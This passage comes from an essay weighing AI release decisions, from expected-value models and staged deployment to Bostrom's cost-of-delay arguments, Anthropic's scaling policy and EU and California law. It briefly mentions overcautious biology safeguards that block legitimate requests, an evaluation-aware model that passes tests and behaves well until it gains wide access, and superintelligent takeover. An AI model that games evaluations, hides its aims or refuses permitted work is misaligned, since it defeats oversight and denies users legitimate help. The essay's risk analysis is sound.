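The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. The three physicists compared these rates, assuming values that made ignition more likely for any quantities they didn't know. They concluded that losses exceed gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. Reaching such temperatures would take far larger bombs than anyone was then considering, according to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the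 Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

They also acknowledged a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who checked the arithmetic of an ignition calculation for a physicist. Hamming told the physicist that the arithmetic seemed right, but that nobody had done experiments at the energies the formulas covered. The physicist replied that he had asked for a check of the arithmetic, not the physics. Hamming's check therefore made a calculation error less likely, but didn't change the chance of a model error.

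The physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped work if the chance of ignition had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had done early calculations, later denied that anyone had found such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. By the formula, someone who believes ignition was impossible should still ask how likely the argument for that is to be wrong. If the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, the chance of ignition given a flaw had to be below about three in a thousand to meet Compton's limit.

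In 1979 two other American physicists confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could ignite. They calculated that the oceans would ignite only if they held 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and a 20-million-megaton bomb set them off.

The physicists of the 1940s were right, and assuming the worst was a good method. AI developers can't easily copy it, because if they assume the worst about a capable model's aims, they will conclude that the model is dangerous. They have to rely instead on evidence that its aims are better than the worst case.

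### Release now or test first?

Suppose a developer can release a system now or first spend some time testing it. A safe release is worth 100 now, or 97 after the delay, and releasing an unsafe system costs 10,000. The test catches 80% of unsafe systems but also rejects 5% of safe ones. A rejected system is never released and is worth 0. If p is the chance that the system is unsafe, the expected values are:

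Release now: 100(1 − p) − 10,000p

Test first: 0.95 × 97(1 − p) − 0.2 × 10,000p

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.0 | 71.2 |
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 91.9 |

At 1%, testing is much better. At 0.1%, the options are about equally good. At 0.01%, the developer should release now, because the delay and false alarms from testing would do more harm than the test would prevent. At 10%, the test misses too many unsafe systems to justify release even if the system passes, so the developer should wait for a better test or a safer system.

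The test is useful only because a bad result would stop the release. If the developer would release the system anyway, the test just delays it.

A more realistic version would let the developer recheck rejected systems. If every safe system that failed the test could still be deployed later at a value of 94, the break-even point would fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500, so testing would be worthwhile for safer systems too.

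### Irreversibility, staged release and disputed odds

A developer who waits can still release later, but may not be able to undo a release. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, for example, nobody can recall every copy. If the worst outcome is permanent, 10,000 may also be far too low a figure for the harm. Raising it to a million moves the break-even point to about 1 in 100,000.

Staged release can make some mistakes reversible. Suppose the developer starts with a small group of users, which reduces the value of a safe release slightly, to 99. If the system is unsafe, there is an 80% chance that the problem shows up at this stage and causes a loss of only 100, and a 20% chance that it appears after full release and causes a loss of 10,000. When p is 0.1%, a staged release is worth 96.8, more than either option in the table.

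Staged deployment works only if failures start small and people notice them. A system that helps one early user make a dangerous virus could do the full damage in the first stage. A system that behaves well until it has wide access would pass the first stage, just as an evaluation-aware model can pass a test.

People also disagree about p, often by a lot. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

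Suppose one expert thinks an AI system has a 1% chance of being unsafe and another thinks 0.01%. Testing before release loses about 7 units of value if the lower estimate is right, while releasing immediately loses about 72 if the higher estimate is right. Testing is therefore better if the higher estimate has at least a 9% chance of being right.

Price draws a similar conclusion about the burden of proof. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk does far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously, so people who want to dismiss it need much stronger evidence. To the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always claim a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, he replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a good reply for superintelligence, but it doesn't justify treating every new chatbot as a threat to humanity.

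### Waiting for proof or consensus

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. Their best argument is that engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by watching it fail, but the first failure of a superintelligent system might kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems can't replace that experience, because those systems couldn't have taken over even if they had tried.

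They propose a ban with no end date, though Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

The flawed-argument formula also lowers very high risk estimates. Suppose an argument puts the probability of disaster at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is then about 81%, so someone with serious doubts about the argument should still oppose building the system.

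In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) reports that Russell was among the first 800 signatories, but that Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

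Consensus is easier to reach than proof, but scientists are still far from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Scientists can also agree and be wrong, as the collider's safety report shows. But requiring them to agree would at least stop one company from relying on an argument that most independent experts reject.

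### Limits on the probability of disaster

Russell would set a maximum acceptable risk and require developers to show that their systems fall below it. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell wrote that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems are safe. Nuclear regulators already work this way. Russell reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a reactor meltdown, they should accept at most a one in 100 million chance per year of extinction, because extinction is so much worse.

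AI company leaders have estimated far higher risks. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Google's Sundar Pichai has put it at 10%. The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports Russell's conclusion that a 10% risk is 10 million times his limit. The comparison is a little unfair because the leaders were guessing at a total risk and his limit is annual, but 10% spread over ten years is still about 1% per year, a million times the limit.

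Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. By contrast, Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable extinction risk.

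A company can't loosen a numerical limit when it falls behind a competitor, but showing that a system meets one is difficult. Aircraft engineers found that testing can't establish such low failure rates. If a safety argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the system would meet the limit of one in 100 million only if the risk given a flaw were below one in 100,000. Three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, would all be flawed only once in a million cases, so the risk in those cases could be as high as 1%. But finding three independent arguments for the safety of a very capable AI system would be extremely hard.

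In practice, the limit would allow systems that are clearly unable to cause extinction and would ban the rest for now. Russell seems comfortable with that. He also told NDTV that governments should set a separate limit for each type of consequence, so an AI tool that sometimes gives bad tax advice wouldn't have to meet the limit for extinction.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom argues that critics of AI development leave out the harm of not building AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Bostrom thinks risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition is a better comparison.

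In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. In his model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every year. By his formula, the best time to launch is after about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. After that, the deaths from further delay outweigh the reduction in risk. At the same rate, it would take about 24 years to reduce the risk to one in 100 million, and about 45% of the people now alive would have died by then.

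In another model, nobody knows how risky the system is, but researchers learn more from tests while they make it safer. The best plan is then to follow a rule that bases the launch on test results instead of a fixed date. This usually leads to a launch within a year or two, unless the system starts out very dangerous. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn the most once they have the real system to study.

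The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that these calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. But the results depend mostly on this assumption, since extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept even higher ones.

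Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of this risk. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

Bostrom's warnings about badly designed pauses don't depend on his life-expectancy figures. A pause might come too early to be useful, move development to less careful countries or military programmes, or let computing power build up, making progress more sudden when it resumes. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. That avoids many of these problems, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

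### Keeping up with competitors

Anthropic used to promise that it would not release potentially unsafe models. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that depends partly on what its competitors do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new rules commit Anthropic to safety measures whatever its competitors do, if it is in the lead. If competitors have strong measures, Anthropic plans to match them, but it won't delay if it still falls short after considerable effort. The policy replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement for "a strong argument" that the risk is acceptable, along with regular risk reports. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself the risk is acceptable if the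 release matters enough to it, and that no step in the policy has to block an unsafe release.

Suppose Anthropic's system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 2% chance. If only the rival releases, the total risk is 2%. If both release and the risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. Anthropic's release therefore lowers the total risk only if it cuts the rival's risk to about 1% or less, or keeps the rival's system out of use.

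Amodei believes Anthropic has this kind of influence. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, he describes a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible development is possible and raises standards for everyone. He points out that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. He also mentions that its safeguards against biological weapons block many legitimate requests from biologists.

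These costs are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that its competitors follow its example. Amodei himself says some competitors advertise their more permissive biology features to win customers from Anthropic.

If every developer reasons this way, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats this as a collective action problem and proposes a treaty. Amodei also supports rules that would bind everyone, and in June 2026 he called for governments to have the power to block model releases.

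On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February change. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably don't agree on what a safe company would do.

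### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must say in advance what level of risk they would accept, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also send regulators a report with their evidence, normally before release, and usually have to arrange outside evaluation. This is close to requiring a safety case, but the companies propose their own risk limits.

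California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

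Companies have to follow the plans they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that.
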